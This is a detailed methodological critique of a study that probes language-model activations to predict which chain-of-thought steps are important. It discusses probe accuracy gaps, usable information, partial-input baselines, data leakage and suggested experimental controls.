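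The sufficiency and attainability scores must both reach 0.8. Nikankin and colleagues also tried other attainability thresholds on MATH-500. Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9 changed little, but 0.99 forced the procedure to keep more steps. The sufficiency threshold is noisy because it rests on five attempts. A shortened chain that leads to the right answer 60 per cent of the time will still meet it, with at least four correct answers, about a third of the time.

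Before looking for important steps, the procedure cuts the chain down to its sufficient prefix, the shortest opening stretch that passes both thresholds. The discarded part is often checking and repetition. On HARP, GPT-OSS's chains average 97 steps, and the sufficient prefix is 64 per cent of the chain. Olmo's chains are longer, averaging 191 steps, but the prefix is 34 per cent.

The model must answer immediately, so where the prefix ends depends on how much the model can compute without writing anything down. Suppose the notebook problem had passed the filters. Step 4, "Two notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 10 dollars", would be removed as a shortcut. If the model could then get from 3x = 15 to the answer 10 without writing out the steps in between, the prefix would end at step 2, and "So x = 5." would receive no label.

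### Tracing influence, then pruning

The goal is the smallest set of prefix steps that still passes both thresholds, which Nikankin and colleagues call the core reasoning subsequence. Testing every possible set is out of the question. A prefix of 60 steps has more than a billion billion subsets. They use a greedy search guided by an influence score:

I(sᵢ, sⱼ) = ‖ ∂(sum of the probabilities of sⱼ's tokens) / ∂(starting vectors of sᵢ's tokens) ‖

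The derivative measures how quickly the probabilities of the later step sⱼ change as the token vectors of the earlier step sᵢ change. The bars denote the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A high score means that small changes to step i would noticeably change the probability the model assigns to step j. One backward pass through the model gives the influence of every earlier step on a given later one.

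The search begins by tracing influence backwards from the last step of the prefix, which it always keeps. Suppose three earlier steps influence that last step with scores of 6, 3 and 1. To cover at least 80 per cent of the total, the search keeps the steps with scores 6 and 3. It then applies the same rule to each of these steps, and so on towards the start of the chain. The search first uses a share of 10 per cent, then 20, and so on, and stops at the first share for which the kept steps pass both thresholds. It labels the steps that the tracing leaves out "removable".

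The procedure then prunes the kept steps. It ranks them by their average influence on later steps and tries deleting them one at a time, starting with the least influential. A deletion stands only if the remaining chain still passes. Otherwise, the step goes to the back of the queue to be tried again later, because other deletions may change its role. Pruning ends when the procedure has tried every remaining step in a row without a successful deletion, and it labels those steps "important".

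Steps deleted during pruning get no label. Nikankin and colleagues regard importance as a matter of degree and label only the steps at the two ends of the scale, where they expect the labels to be most reliable. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset, on average 24 to 39 per cent of prefix steps are removable and 17 to 30 per cent are important, which leaves 40 to 53 per cent unlabelled.

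They also ran the search with other rankings. When Gemini-2.5-Pro chose and ranked the steps from the text, the core was between 31 and 43 per cent of the prefix. A random order, with no tracing, gave 22 to 33 per cent, and the influence scores gave 18 to 31 per cent. Gemini's ranking was worse than a random order in every setting. The influence scores were only 2 to 4 percentage points better than a random order in nine of the ten settings, and 2 points worse in the tenth (Olmo on HARP). Replacing the gradient with two other attribution methods made little difference on MATH-500.

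### What "important" means here

On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues summarise an important step as one whose removal prevents the model from reaching the right answer. This is true of the pruned chain, but deleting a single step from the full chain rarely has a measurable effect, because the remaining steps are usually enough to reach the answer. Suppose a chain calculates the price of a notebook by two methods. The model can still answer if either calculation is removed, but not if both are. Pruning deletes one, and whichever remains is labelled "important". The label therefore shows that a step belongs to one small set of steps that is sufficient for the answer, and the chain may contain other such sets.

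The search never tries to delete the last step of the prefix, so each chain has one step that is labelled important by default. On GPT-OSS's HARP chains, where the core averages about 14 steps, these steps make up roughly one in fourteen important labels. The model first becomes able to answer after this step, so a probe might recognise it from signs that the answer is now available.

The labels often look odd. In GPT-OSS's MATH-500 chains, "Let's compute vectors." is labelled important, while "Let's analyze." and "13/9 = 52/36." are labelled removable. The full-context probe classified all three correctly, but it wrongly classified the important step "So 4x = 16y − 25." as removable. Some of the odd labels may be noise from the five-attempt test. Others may be right, because a short announcement can steer the model towards a method even though it contains no mathematics.

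### Accuracy with and without context

The standard probe is the two-layer network with 128 hidden units described earlier, which receives a step's averages from every layer. Nikankin and colleagues train it for 30 passes over data with balanced classes, so chance accuracy is 50 per cent. They split the data by step and report the score from the pass that does best on the evaluation steps. Both choices may inflate the scores. The context-free probe has the same design and training.

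| Model | Dataset | Full-context accuracy (%) | Context-free accuracy (%) | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | HARP | 80.0 | 68.9 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | HARP | 80.6 | 56.7 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | HARP | 82.5 | 57.3 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-14B | HARP | 82.5 | 72.7 | 9.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | HARP | 81.6 | 70.5 | 11.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MATH-500 | 83.8 | 75.6 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | MATH-500 | 80.5 | 57.6 | 22.9 |
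| DeepSeek-7B | MATH-500 | 83.5 | 60.3 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-14B | MATH-500 | 80.5 | 61.5 | 19.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | MATH-500 | 82.8 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

The main text of the paper gives the drop as 10 to 20 per cent, but these figures from its appendix range from about 8 to 25 percentage points, and four of the ten gaps exceed 20. The ranges still disagree if "per cent" means a relative decline, because the appendix figures would then range from 10 to 31 per cent.

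The accuracy gap is almost certainly real. Nikankin and colleagues tried ten probe designs on each kind of vector, from a single linear layer to a network with 4,096 hidden units. In all ten settings, the worst full-context probe beat the best context-free one. Variation between random splits is usually below 1 point on HARP and reaches about 2.6 points on MATH-500 for the standard probe, which is small compared with most of the gaps.

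The size of the gap is much less certain. Full-context accuracy stays between 80.0 and 83.8 per cent, while context-free accuracy ranges from 56.7 to 75.6 per cent, so nearly all the variation in the gap comes from context-free accuracy. With an isolated step, the probe achieves three-quarters of its full-context above-chance accuracy for GPT-OSS on MATH-500, but less than a quarter for DeepSeek-7B on HARP.

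The problems don't obviously explain this, because Olmo and the two smaller DeepSeek models worked on the same ones. The amount of data doesn't explain it either. Olmo reaches 72.3 per cent on MATH-500 with only slightly more labelled steps than DeepSeek-14B, while DeepSeek-7B, with around 20,000 labelled steps on HARP, gets no higher than 58.3 per cent with any probe design. DeepSeek-14B does fall from 72.7 per cent on HARP to 61.5 on MATH-500, where it has about one-eleventh as many labelled steps, by a rough estimate from the reported averages.

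On HARP, all ten context-free probes for DeepSeek-1.5B, the smallest model, score between 56.7 and 56.9 per cent. With context, the same probe designs score between 75.6 and 80.6 per cent. Without context, a network with thousands of hidden units does no better than a linear layer, so both may be using the same crude feature, such as the step's length. This would happen if massive activations on the isolated first token dominated the vector, which could be the case in all three DeepSeek models. This explanation is incomplete, because DeepSeek-14B does well on isolated HARP steps. Still, the gaps of 8 to 11 points for GPT-OSS and Olmo are probably a better guide to what context adds than the gaps above 20. It would be easy to check whether the DeepSeek probes' predictions follow step length.

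### Classifiers that work from text

The TF-IDF and sentence-transformer baselines represent each step without its context. The full-context probe beats both in every setting. Nikankin and colleagues describe the two baselines as moderately accurate and write that weaker encoders "often" do worse than stronger ones. So in some settings, simple text features seem to do about as well as isolated activations, which fits the suspicion that isolated activations from some models encode the step poorly.

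Gemini-2.5-Pro judged whether steps were important, using 1,500 steps for each model and dataset, half of them important. It never got more than 60 per cent right, even when given the whole chain. Nikankin and colleagues take this to suggest that the text alone is probably insufficient.

Gemini's prompt weakens that inference because it defines a step as non-removable if any later sentence would lose its logical basis without it. Under that rule, "Let x be the price of one notebook." is non-removable, since later steps use x. But a model given "3x + 5 = 20" straight after the problem can easily guess what x stands for, so the deletion procedure might well find the sentence removable. Gemini was judging logical support, while the labels record what the model can do without a step when many other steps are missing too.

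In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested readers of the text more thoroughly, using a different measure of importance. They define a step's importance as its advantage, the probability that the model reaches its final answer after the step minus the probability before it. They estimate these probabilities by letting the model continue 50 times from every point in a chain. In one geometry chain, two sentences both begin "Alternatively, maybe" and raise a possible error. The first left the probability unchanged, but the second led the model to a sign error in one coordinate and increased the probability from about 52 to 94 per cent.

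Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are highly confident that it changes the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2 per cent of steps qualify, so they score classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing gives roughly 0.02. Because the labels are estimates, even a perfect classifier could not reach 1. For chains from Qwen3-1.7B that end in a correct answer, they put the practical ceiling between 0.51 and 0.64. Judges without training did poorly. Models trained for the task reached only 0.065 to 0.10 on correct chains, but 0.28 to 0.30 on incorrect ones from the same set of benchmarks, about half the ceiling. Mistakes may be easier to spot. Incorrect chains also often change course in the sentence that states the final answer, which is an easy pattern to learn.

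This supports the view that importance is hard to infer from text, particularly in correct chains, the only kind that Nikankin and colleagues label. But the two measures pick out different steps. Du and colleagues let the model go on reasoning, so a routine calculation it would have done anyway has an advantage of zero. The sufficiency measure makes the model answer immediately, so it may need that same calculation. Du and colleagues didn't train probes on the activations of the model that wrote the chains, so we don't know whether such probes would do better on their labels. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (2026) reports that small probes on activations can identify important sentences, and presents them as a substitute that takes much less compute than resampling measures that need hundreds of continuations per prompt.

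### Controls for the probe's accuracy

The influence scores come from the model's gradients, and the probe reads the same model's activations. The probe might therefore have learned to predict the gradient ranking rather than whether the model can do without a step. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by training probes on labels from the random-order search, which uses no gradients. Accuracy stayed between 75 and 83 per cent. Compared with the original labels, it was slightly higher for two of the five models on HARP and 2 to 6 points lower for all five on MATH-500. With purely random labels, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, which shows that the probe isn't exploiting a flaw in the evaluation that would work for any labels.

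The random-order result may also ease the concern about leaving out steps in the middle of the importance scale. The random-order search has no tracing stage, so it presumably labels every deleted step as removable, including those that would otherwise go unlabeled. If so, high accuracy doesn't depend on keeping only the extremes. However, these figures are for full-context probes, so it is unknown whether the accuracy gap would be the same size with random-order labels.

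Another control replaces the trained model with a randomly weighted model of the same design. Probes on its activations do worse than probes on the trained model, but better than chance. They can beat chance because even random weights turn different words into different vectors, and a probe can learn which words tend to occur in important steps. Some of the 80 per cent therefore reflects the wording of the steps and could be reached without a trained reasoning model.

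Nikankin and colleagues then compared the probe's predictions with simple properties of each step:

- its relative position in the chain and its length in tokens
- how many numbers and arithmetic symbols it contains
- its average TF-IDF similarity to earlier steps, and its similarity to the prompt
- whether it contains stock phrases for filler, verification, planning, computation or recalling a fact

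Each feature has only a low correlation with the predictions. A linear regression on all of them does better than chance but much worse than the probe. This rules out the simplest explanations, such as a probe that only detects long sentences full of numbers. It is weaker evidence against combinations of features, because the probe, unlike the regression, is nonlinear. The features are also rather crude. For example, a step that repeats one earlier result exactly will have a low average similarity to the chain if the other ninety steps are about something else.

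Single-layer probes have similar accuracy whichever layer they use, but no single layer or token position matches the full vector. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that importance is distributed across the activations. However, probes on the second-to-last layer alone reach 77 to 83 per cent, only 0.3 to 6 points below the standard probe. Most layers seem to contain much the same information, and combining them seems to help with the harder cases. Translating the probe's weights into vocabulary items to interpret them produced only meaningless fragments.

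### Reading one model's chain with another

Two experiments on transfer between models gave very different results. In one, Nikankin and colleagues passed reasoning chains written by one model through a second model, then trained new probes on the second model's activations using the labels from the first. These probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the first model's activations, and their predictions for individual steps usually agreed.

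In the other experiment, Nikankin and colleagues applied an existing probe to another model's activations. Models have vectors of different lengths, so the researchers first learned a linear map from one model's second-to-last layer to the other's. Accuracy fell to between 65 and 70 per cent within the DeepSeek family. When the probe came from GPT-OSS, it was between 50 and 55 per cent, close to guessing. The mapped vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the real ones, but a few very large shared components can produce such a similarity even when the map loses everything the probe uses. Nikankin and colleagues also say that the drop could come from an imperfect map or from a real difference in how the models represent importance.

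DeepSeek-7B receives only the text when it processes a chain that GPT-OSS wrote. DeepSeek-7B and its probe are therefore a text-only baseline for GPT-OSS, with full context and labelled examples. This baseline does as well as a probe on GPT-OSS's own activations, so the information about step importance is in the text. Gemini's low score shows that it failed to extract this information, but it had no labelled examples and used a somewhat different definition of importance.

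Nikankin and colleagues write that activations contain more information than tokens for this task. That can't be literally true of r_full, because the model computes those activations from the prompt and the chain, but activations can make the information easier for a small classifier to use. The comparison between r_full and r_free still stands, since an isolated step lacks the rest of the text. But the transfer result casts doubt on the idea that the probe draws on knowledge private to the model that wrote the chain.

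### What the design leaves open

The context-free condition removes both the prompt and the earlier reasoning, so the loss of either could explain the gap. With only the prompt as context, a probe might classify "So remainder 3." as important because the problem asks for a remainder. In other cases, such as the repeated "So x = 5.", the previous step might be enough context. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the prompt and the earlier reasoning are both necessary, but to show this they would need to test representations with partial context.

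All the problems are mathematical, which Nikankin and colleagues name as a limitation, and coding and open-ended problems are the natural next tests. Mathematics suits the method because a program can check the answers and one derived equation often replaces all the steps before it. In an essay or a legal argument, many steps may each contribute a little, and no small set of them may be sufficient. The chains also all end in correct answers, so the labels don't cover steps that lead a model to a wrong answer. Those steps would matter most to someone monitoring reasoning for errors.

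Finally, the original labels cover only steps at the two ends of the importance scale. About half of the prefix steps lie in between and are unlabelled, so the accuracy of 80 to 84 per cent, measured on labelled steps, may not carry over to a whole chain. The trained probe could score the unlabelled steps without any new labelling. If it has learned a graded measure of importance, most of their scores should fall between those of the removable and the important steps.

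## What an accuracy gap measures and what can distort it

An accuracy gap is the difference between two probes' scores, so it depends on the probes and the test steps as well as the vectors. Part of the gap that Nikankin and colleagues found could arise because the model encodes isolated steps badly, or because the full-context probe can detect which problem a step belongs to. Separating these effects from the context's contribution requires defining what the gap should estimate.

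### Usable information

The standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another is mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The mutual information between an input X and a label Y is H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. This measure assumes unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't. Processing an input can never increase its mutual information with a label, a result known as the data processing inequality.

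Xu and colleagues replace the all-powerful observer with a limited one. The analyst first chooses a predictive family V, the set of predictors that the observer may use, such as all linear probes. Then:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any predictor f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the true label y after receiving x, and H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. The difference, called usable information or V-information, cannot be negative because the definition requires every family to include predictors that ignore the input. With equal numbers of important and removable steps, the best prediction without input gives each label a probability of 50 per cent, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit and usable information lies between 0 and 1 bit.

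Computation can increase usable information. Decrypting a message makes it much more useful to an ordinary reader without increasing its mutual information with the plans it describes. A language model's layers may process a reasoning step in a similar way, so activations can contain more usable information than the text they come from. They can also contain less. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation may have high total information about a label but little usable information if it encodes the label in a highly nonlinear form.

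### Why accuracy is coarser than log-loss

The log-loss, −log₂ f[x](y), depends on the probability the probe gives the true label. It is 0.97 bits on a step where that probability is 0.51 and 0.01 bits where it is 0.99, but accuracy counts each as one correct answer.

Context can therefore be informative without changing accuracy. Suppose that 80 per cent of the steps with a certain wording are important. Without context, a probe does best by predicting "important" with 80 per cent confidence, for an average loss of 0.72 bits. Suppose also that context divides these steps into two equal groups, in which 95 and 65 per cent are important. "Important" is still the better guess in both groups, so accuracy stays at 80 per cent, but the average loss falls to 0.61 bits.

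Probes with the same accuracy can also supply very different amounts of information. For example, two well-calibrated probes might each get 80 per cent of a balanced set right. One that is 80 per cent confident about every step supplies 0.28 bits per step, while one that is certain about 60 per cent of the steps and guesses the rest supplies 0.60 bits per step.

A few confident mistakes can dominate log-loss. A probe that gives the true label a probability of 0.001 has a loss of about 10 bits on that step. Probes often become overconfident in long training, so an analyst who reports log-loss should first recalibrate the probabilities on separate data. It makes sense to report both accuracy and log-loss.

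### The gain from context, and conditional probing

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, defined the contribution of context for single words. They take a contextual vector R and a control function c that strips the context away, for instance by mapping the vector back to the bare word. For a label T, the gain is:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

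The definition carries over to reasoning steps. If every step in every context has a distinct r_full, then some function recovers the step's text from r_full, and running the model on that text gives r_free. So r_free is in principle a function of r_full, and the true gain can't be negative.

An analyst has to estimate the gain by training a probe on each kind of vector and subtracting their average log-losses. Each probe falls short of the best possible prediction by some amount, which gives:

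estimated gain = true gain + shortfall of the r_free probe − shortfall of the r_full probe

If the r_free probe has more trouble than the other probe extracting what its vectors contain, the estimate is too high. The estimate can also be negative, which Pimentel and colleagues call undesired behaviour and have no remedy for.

Pimentel and colleagues also argue that the true gain reflects the task more than the model. By the data processing inequality, the contextual vectors for a whole sentence hold the same information as the sentence, so the gain measures how much the labels depend on context. For parts of speech, the language model BERT yielded higher estimates than the context-free control in only five of eleven languages, and they conclude that words are not very ambiguous with respect to part of speech. For the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's estimates were higher in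 all eleven languages, but by at most 12 per cent. A true gain for step importance would likewise measure how much a step's importance depends on its surroundings, whichever model encodes it.

Subtracting two probes' scores has another drawback, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, illustrate with an extreme case. Imagine a vector that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it open. Few words are that ambiguous, so a probe on this vector does worse than a probe on the bare word, and the difference is negative even though the vector supplies what the word lacks. Their solution is to give the baseline B to both probes:

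ordinary difference = Perf(R) − Perf(B)

conditional difference = Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

Perf is a probe's score, the brackets join two vectors end to end, and the zeros replace the missing vector. When the score is log-loss, the conditional difference estimates I_V(R → Y | B), the usable information that R adds to B. For part of speech in ELMo, an older language model, the ordinary difference fell from 0.20 bits at the first contextual layer to 0.16 at the second. The conditional difference fell from 0.22 to 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the bare word already supplied.

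The accuracy gap is the accuracy of the probe on r_full minus that of the probe on r_free. If r_full encodes a step's surroundings well but its wording less precisely, the gap understates what the context adds. Suppose the probe on r_free classifies 70 of 100 steps correctly, the probe on r_full 80, and a probe on both 88. The accuracy gap is 10 points, but the conditional difference, which is the gain from adding r_full to r_free, is 18. Nikankin and colleagues don't report a probe on both vectors, although they have both for every labelled step.

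### The ceiling for a step without its context

As the two occurrences of "So x = 5." illustrate, a context-free classifier can do no better than choose the more common label for each text t. Over a whole dataset, this gives it a ceiling:

ceiling = sum over t of P(t) × max[P(important | t), P(removable | t)]

Suppose that 100 labelled steps are all copies of three sentences. Forty are copies of a formula line, 32 of them labelled important. Another forty are copies of a filler line, 32 of them labelled removable. The last twenty are copies of a checking line, half of them labelled important. A context-free classifier can label at most 32 formula lines, 32 filler lines and 10 checking lines correctly, for a maximum accuracy of 74 per cent. If the context determines every label, a full-context classifier can reach 100 per cent. The gap of 26 points would then come entirely from the missing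 context.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset in which this ceiling is as low as possible. They started from natural language inference (NLI), where a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They made three copies of each example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A classifier that receives only the hypothesis can't do better than chance, while one that receives both sentences can answer correctly by copying the premise.

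In a second version, they hid the label in two code words, one in each sentence. For example, code word A in the premise means "entailment" if the hypothesis contains B, "contradiction" if it contains F and "neutral" if it contains D. Neither sentence alone gives any information about the label, but the two together determine it. A reasoning step's importance may also depend partly on how the step combines with its context.

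For real chains, the ceiling on context-free accuracy is unknown, because a text that occurs only once doesn't show how often it would get the other label. The best context-free classifier's score on new chains is a lower bound. Short steps allow a more direct check, because a step like "Let's analyze." probably recurs across thousands of chains. Nikankin and colleagues have released all their labelled steps, so anyone could count how often the recurring ones get each label. In their printed examples, "But we need actual integer values." is removable, while "We need count of pairs (a,b) such that a*b divisible by 5." is important. Both state a requirement, but their wording differs enough that a text classifier might learn to separate them.

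### When the step alone is enough

The opposite result, high accuracy without context, has a longer history in NLI. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained classifiers on ten datasets using the hypothesis alone, although the label is meant to depend on how the hypothesis relates to the premise. The classifiers did better than always choosing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On SNLI, they were right 69 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the most common label. On another dataset they beat the best published system, with 86.6 per cent against 80.6.

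The SNLI result is probably due to how the dataset was collected. Its makers showed crowd workers an image caption and asked for one hypothesis per label, and the workers tended to choose different words for different labels. A partial-input baseline is a classifier that receives only part of the input. If it succeeds, the label is predictable from that part.

A successful partial-input baseline shows that part of the input contains a cue to the label, but not that a classifier with access to the whole input ignores the rest. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that a partial-input baseline labels correctly and edited the context so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input often changed their predictions to match, even when the unedited sentence strongly suggested the old label.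 *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the same distinction to language models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. To test whether a judge relies on a cue that a baseline has revealed, the study moves the cue, leaves the error in place and checks whether the judge's answer changes.

For GPT-OSS on MATH-500, the probe of Nikankin and colleagues labels about three-quarters of isolated steps correctly, so the wording of a step predicts its label well. GPT-OSS may still rely heavily on the context when it processes those steps, and this would be possible even if the accuracy gap were zero.

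A fragment of context can also raise accuracy through a regularity of the dataset that has nothing to do with inference. Feng and colleagues' classifier reached 70.1 per cent on SNLI with the hypothesis alone, 74.6 when they added only the last noun of the premise, and 88.3 with both full sentences. Adding the noun "camera", for example, led it to correctly label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because people near cameras in the training data are usually smiling. In reasoning chains, the obvious candidate for such a regularity is the identity of the problem.

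### Detecting the chain instead of the step

Chains differ in the proportion of their steps that are important. Suppose that 90 per cent of steps are important in half of a dataset's chains and 10 per cent in the other half. The dataset as a whole is balanced, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. If the analyst assigns individual steps at random to the training and test sets, nearly every test step will have other steps from its chain in the training set. A probe can then reach 90 per cent accuracy by identifying the chain and predicting its more common label, without learning what distinguishes important steps from unimportant ones within a chain.

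Full-context vectors make the chain easy to identify because they can reflect the problem's subject, such as notebooks or a rectangle. Isolated steps reveal the problem less often, usually through a name or an unusual number. In the example, if r_free reveals nothing about the chain, its probe stays at 50 per cent and the accuracy gap is 40 points, even though context doesn't help distinguish steps within a chain.

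Nikankin and colleagues describe splitting the data by labelled step, and neither their paper nor their project page mentions keeping the steps of a chain together. The wording suggests that steps from the same chain ended up in both sets, but this is not established. Checking their released code should settle it.

If steps from the same chain were split between the training and test sets, the effect on accuracy could be large. Based on the reported averages, a GPT-OSS chain on HARP has roughly 37 labelled steps, and after balancing, the training set would contain about twenty other steps from the same chain as a given test step. Chains also vary widely in the share of the sufficient prefix that can be removed, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. If the share of important steps among a chain's labelled steps were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, a classifier that only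 identified which chain a step came from would reach 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 to 84 per cent for the full-context probes.

Another result is compatible with this. Full-context accuracy is about the same on MATH-500 as on HARP, which has roughly six to ten times as many chains. More chains would normally help a probe learn what important steps have in common. They would help much less if most of the accuracy came from a test step's companions, because the number of companions per step is similar in the two datasets. This is only a hint, because noise in the labels might also cap accuracy at the same level in both.

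The study's controls don't rule out that a probe scores well by detecting which chain a step comes from. Random labels give every chain roughly the same share of important steps, so detecting the chain no longer helps. With labels from the random-order search, the share does vary by chain, and a probe could still exploit that. The randomly weighted model's above-chance score could also partly reflect chain detection, since even random attention mixes earlier words into a step's vector. A better control would shuffle the labels within each chain. This keeps each chain's share of important steps but removes any link between a label and its particular step, so any accuracy above 50 per cent would have to come from detecting the chain.

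A related experiment measured this effect directly, and its result is more reassuring. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step in a chain and let the model continue. They then trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations to predict whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or follow it. They kept all examples from one question in the same set, and accuracy changed by at most 2 points when they dropped this rule. But they averaged fewer than three examples per question, compared with the roughly twenty companions estimated above, and they compressed each vector to 128 numbers, which makes it harder to memorise questions. The effect in the step-importance experiment could therefore be considerably larger than 2 points.

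Jia and Mu found a much bigger distortion in their labels. When they assigned the labels partly by keyword, a probe reached 99.9 per cent accuracy. After a language model relabelled the ambiguous cases, the same probe design reached 75.0 per cent on the same activations. The keyword labels had depended on the kind of change the researchers had made to the step, which the probe could detect from the activations. No split of the data would have exposed this shortcut, because it works just as well on new questions.

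Mendi and Bent (2026) warn in *Why2Speak* that unbalanced classes and text that gives away the label can also distort probes of a model's decision to speak or stay silent. The step-importance experiment reduces both problems by balancing the classes and deleting shortcut steps, but balancing across the whole dataset leaves each chain as unbalanced as before.

### Missing from the text or badly encoded

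A probe on r_free can score low for two reasons. The step's text may not contain what the probe needs, so the ceiling limits the score. Or the text may contain it, but the model, run on a fragment that starts in the middle of an argument, may produce a vector from which the probe can't extract it. Attention sinks are one way this can happen. In the gain formula, poor encoding increases the r_free probe's shortfall and leaves the true gain unchanged.

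A text-only baseline on the same steps can separate the two explanations. Suppose the r_full probe reaches 82 per cent accuracy, the r_free probe 57, and a classifier on word counts 68. The word counts also come from the isolated step, so missing context can't explain why the r_free probe scores 11 points lower than the word-count classifier. Those 11 points reflect encoding, and at most the other 14 points of the 25-point gap can reflect information that the step lacks. If the word-count classifier had also scored 57 per cent, missing information would be more likely but not certain, because word counts are crude and might miss the same information as the r_free probe.

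Nikankin and colleagues' text-only baselines provide most of what this test needs, including a version of ModernBERT that could adapt to fragments during training. They compare each baseline with r_full, but comparing it with r_free is more useful for interpreting the gap. For each model, the best context-free classifier should replace the r_free probe in the subtraction. This matters most for the two smaller DeepSeek models, whose isolated activations give only 57 to 60 per cent accuracy.

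Each model wrote its own chains, so DeepSeek-7B's low score could come from its activations or from the style of its steps. Having each model encode the other's steps would also help separate these explanations. If DeepSeek-7B's activations did much worse than GPT-OSS's on GPT-OSS's isolated steps, the encoder would be the cause. If GPT-OSS's activations also scored about 57 per cent on DeepSeek-7B's isolated steps, the wording of those steps would be the likelier cause. Nikankin and colleagues ran this kind of exchange, but only with full context.

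### Probe size and the best epoch

Usable information and the accuracy gap both depend on the predictive family. The table shows the accuracy gaps, in percentage points, on HARP for four of the ten probe designs that Nikankin and colleagues tried.

| Model | Linear, layers averaged | Linear, all layers | Two-layer, 128 units | Two-layer, 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.4 | 9.5 | 11.1 | 10.4 |
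| DeepSeek-1.5B | 18.9 | 20.7 | 23.9 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 20.2 | 23.7 | 25.2 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 6.6 | 8.7 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 4.6 | 8.1 | 11.1 | 10.1 |

The simplest probe gives the smallest gap for every model. For Olmo, the gap more than doubles between the first and third columns, almost entirely because the full-context score rises from 75.0 to 81.6 per cent. Detecting some of what r_full adds seems to require a nonlinear probe or a comparison of layers. But a more flexible probe is also better at memorising chains, so the table can't show whether the gap grows because the probe detects more of this information or because it memorises more.

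Researchers disagree about which size to prefer. A common view is that a probe should be simple, because a complex one may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the vectors encode. Pimentel and colleagues reject that distinction and recommend the best-performing probe, since it gives the tightest estimate of mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property. Xu and colleagues add that an overly simple family can't express the relationship and a complex one may overfit. It seems best to report an accuracy gap at several sizes, as Nikankin and colleagues do, and to choose any headline size on separate data.

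A probe can also reach high accuracy without showing how it does so. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the bits needed to describe both the probe and its errors. One probe reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on a control task with random labels, but it kept 214 and 137 units in its second and third layers. Probes for the real linguistic task needed only 33 to 75. Likewise, a probe that stores a separate base rate for each of a thousand chains should have a longer description than one that uses a general sign of importance.

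Nikankin and colleagues report the best of 30 epochs (passes over the training data), which inflates accuracy because the best score is partly luck. For DeepSeek-1.5B, MATH-500 provides roughly 440 evaluation steps, estimated from the reported averages. With that many steps, the best of 30 independent rounds of random guessing would average about 55 per cent. The real inflation is smaller because successive epochs of one probe are far from independent. HARP has several thousand evaluation steps, so even the best of 30 independent rounds would average less than 52 per cent. Random-label probes stayed at 50 per cent in what Nikankin and colleagues describe as the same setup, which is some evidence that the inflation is small. Selection also raises accuracy on both sides of the gap, which cancels part of the effect. Choosing the best epoch probably changes these gaps by a point or two at most,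 and is a much smaller concern than a split that puts steps from the same chain in both the training and evaluation sets.

### Changes to the experiment

The first change is to hold out whole problems (a grouped split), so that memorised base rates are useless. If full-context accuracy stayed near 80 per cent, leakage would largely cease to be a concern.

Some chain-level information would still remain. Easy problems might have more removable steps, for example, and a probe could detect an easy problem it had not seen before. Taking equal numbers of important and removable steps from each chain removes this advantage. Alternatively, the analyst can compute AUROC only from pairs of steps in the same chain, which cancels out anything the whole chain shares.

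Analysts need separate data for choosing the layer, epoch and probe size. In a nested design, the analyst sets aside some of the training problems, makes every choice on those, and then scores the test problems once. This is particularly important for studies that probe layers separately, because picking the best of 48 layers on the test set favors layers that scored well by chance. The resulting inflation in accuracy may differ between r_free and r_full if one varies more from layer to layer.

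The analyst could divide the gap into parts by training a separate probe for each of two kinds of partial context: the prompt alone, and a mismatched context taken from an unrelated chain. The scores below are invented.

| What precedes the step | Accuracy (%) | Added to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57 | |
| Part of an unrelated chain | 66 | 9 points from more normal encoding |
| The prompt | 71 | 5 points from the problem |
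| The prompt and earlier reasoning | 80 | 9 points from the reasoning |

With these numbers, the naive gap would be 23 points, of which the real context would contribute 14. This division is approximate, since wrong referents and abrupt joins can lower the two middle scores. It can also depend on whether the prompt or the earlier reasoning is added first. As with Feng and colleagues' code words, the prompt might add little by itself but a lot once the earlier reasoning is present.

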